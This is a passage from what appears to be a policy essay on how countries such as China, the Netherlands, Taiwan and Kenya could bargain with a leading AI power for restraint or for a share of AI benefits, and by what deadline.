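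China can take more reassurance from these arguments than Kenya can. The United States does not need a decisive strategic advantage to break a promise to Kenya, because it can already do so with little harm to itself. It cut its aid in 2025 without such an advantage.

### What different countries could secure, and by when

| Country | What it could threaten or withhold | What it could secure | Deadline |
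|---|---|---|---|
| A rival such as China | An attack on data centres, or a faster AI programme of its own | Limits on military AI, inspections, perhaps chips held abroad | Before the leader could survive its retaliation |
| A key supplier such as the Netherlands or Taiwan | Chips or the machines that make them | Lasting access to AI, and data centres on its own territory | Before the leader could replace it |
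| A country such as Kenya | Very little alone | Training, equipment, electricity, models it can download | Before it gives up anything permanent in return |

A rival's threat is most believable when its survival is at stake. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong post, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI, largely because of commitment problems. But the analysts whom Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely such a war is. China might risk war to avoid domination, but few people would believe a threat to attack American data centres over an unpaid share of AI profits. China could therefore probably secure American restraint more easily than money. Patell and Guest also warn that a rival might use American offers of restraint to press for much more than respect for its sovereignty.

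Countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment can make a less dangerous threat. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that they should be prepared to sell these to China if the United States denies them its best AI. The United States could retaliate, since Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American weapons. The post advises suppliers to start pressing for guarantees now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

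In the example, B refused A's offer because signing meant giving up 80. Kenya, by contrast, has no frontier AI programme to close, so it loses nothing by accepting a promise of future benefits, as long as it does not plan its budget around them. It might also gain from guarantees that stronger countries negotiate, since the leader may give up little more by building an AI system that respects every country's sovereignty than by building one that respects only China's.

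In return for such a promise, Kenya would do better to offer something it could take back than to give up permanent rights to, say, a mineral deposit. It could lease the rights for five years at a time and renew the lease only if the promised training and equipment had arrived.
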